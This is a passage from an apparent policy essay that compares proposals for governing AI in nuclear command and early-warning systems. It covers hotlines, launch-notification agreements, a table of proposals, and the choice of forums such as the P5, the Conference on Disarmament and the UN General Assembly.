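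In *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a European Leadership Network commentary, Nikita Gryazin takes the idea of a treaty seriously but wants governments to start with smaller steps. He says they should test their hotlines regularly, set up new ones where none exist, and add AI incidents to their crisis procedures. They could also exchange their national principles on human control and notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. Each nuclear-armed state would review its own safeguards repeatedly as it introduced AI.

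Gryazin also sets minimum requirements for human control. Leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The test state does poorly on these requirements. Its president has the authority, but he may not know that a model ranked the warnings unless the officer mentions it. He can hardly question the assumptions behind a list that someone is reading aloud, and he may not have the time.

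These four requirements test human control better than anything in the other proposals. But Gryazin offers them as a minimum for good practice, not as the text of a rule. If the test state fell short, other governments would not know unless it told them, and they would have no legal claim.

He bases the exchanges on the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), under which states notify each other of large military activities and can ask for explanations of unusual ones. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia about the troops gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer, and invaded that month. This is discouraging, but Russia was preparing a war, and notices can't stop a government that wants to start one. A false alarm from a warning model would be an accident, so both sides would have a reason to clear it up.

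Nuclear-armed rivals have also agreed to legally binding notices more readily than to most other binding measures. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement on missile tests in 2005, and China and Russia agreed to notify each other of launches in 2009. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement.

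A binding rule on AI could take the same form, but its drafters would have to choose the right event to trigger a report. Few governments would agree to report every new model, because rivals would then know where to look for weaknesses. They might agree to report any false alarm that reached the head of government. The United States and Russia could add such a duty to their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The test state could keep its model, but if the model ever misled the president, the state would have to tell its rival or break the law. The rival would often not know that there was anything to report.

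| Proposal | Intended parties | Is the test case a breach? | Who would know? | What would follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft code for NC3 | All states | Yes, but only because one person decides | A monitoring body with undefined powers | Nothing in law for good practice |
| P5 framework | The P5, later all nuclear-armed states | If there is no second source or no air gap | National auditors | Political cost |
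| US–Chinese proposals | China and the United States | Depends on an unwritten definition | Nobody abroad | Perhaps a call on the hotline |
| Ban on research and development | Nuclear-armed states | Probably not | Nobody abroad | Not stated |
| Treaty in the Rome Declaration | Not stated | If the integration was "reckless" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Step-by-step measures | Nuclear-armed states; OSCE members for conventional forces | Falls short of the minimum for human control | National reviewers | Political cost |

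### Where to negotiate

Two governments can usually agree faster than five or nine, and they can design the rules around their own systems. A bilateral agreement may also avoid the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. The 1971 agreement took effect when the two governments signed it, without a Senate vote. American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit the armed forces in a militarily significant way. A ban on warning models might meet that test, but an exchange of notices is unlikely to.

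An agreement between China and the United States has the most momentum. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. A three-way text with Russia may also be possible, since the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November. Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than those on other nuclear or AI issues, because worry about AI has made governments more willing to cooperate. It also stresses that any proposal has to suit Beijing. But with so few parties to the agreement, India and Pakistan would go on as before, and states without nuclear weapons would have no right to complain of a breach.

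The P5 already meet to discuss nuclear risks, and their experts have compiled a common glossary of nuclear terms that they could extend to AI. The Future of Life Institute found in early 2025 that the P5's official expert dialogue did not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network commentary urges the five states to adopt a common agenda on human control, incidents and how to treat AI-generated warnings. Britain and France would bring the 2022 wording, which comes closest to covering the test case. But all five would have to agree, and China and Russia have never accepted that wording. They would most likely agree only on a promise that a human will make the final decision, which the test state already keeps.

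All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. It works by consensus, so a single member can stop it from starting talks. India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty there in 1996, and the treaty's supporters had to take it to the General Assembly for adoption. The treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not. The Conference has produced no treaty since 1996. For most of the time since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons. The consensus rule reassures nuclear-armed states that nobody can outvote them, but it would also let a government that wanted to keep its warning model block any talks about it.

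The General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can block it. It adopted resolution 80/23 on human control without the support of any nuclear-armed state, and in 2017 a conference it convened adopted the nuclear ban treaty by 122 votes to 1. A similar conference could write a clear ban on the test state's model within a year or two, but the test state would not join. The Assembly might achieve more by asking a group of experts to define terms such as "human control" and "incident". Smaller groups of states could then use those definitions. If Washington, Beijing and Moscow had already agreed on a text, the Assembly could also recommend it to every other state, including India and Pakistan.
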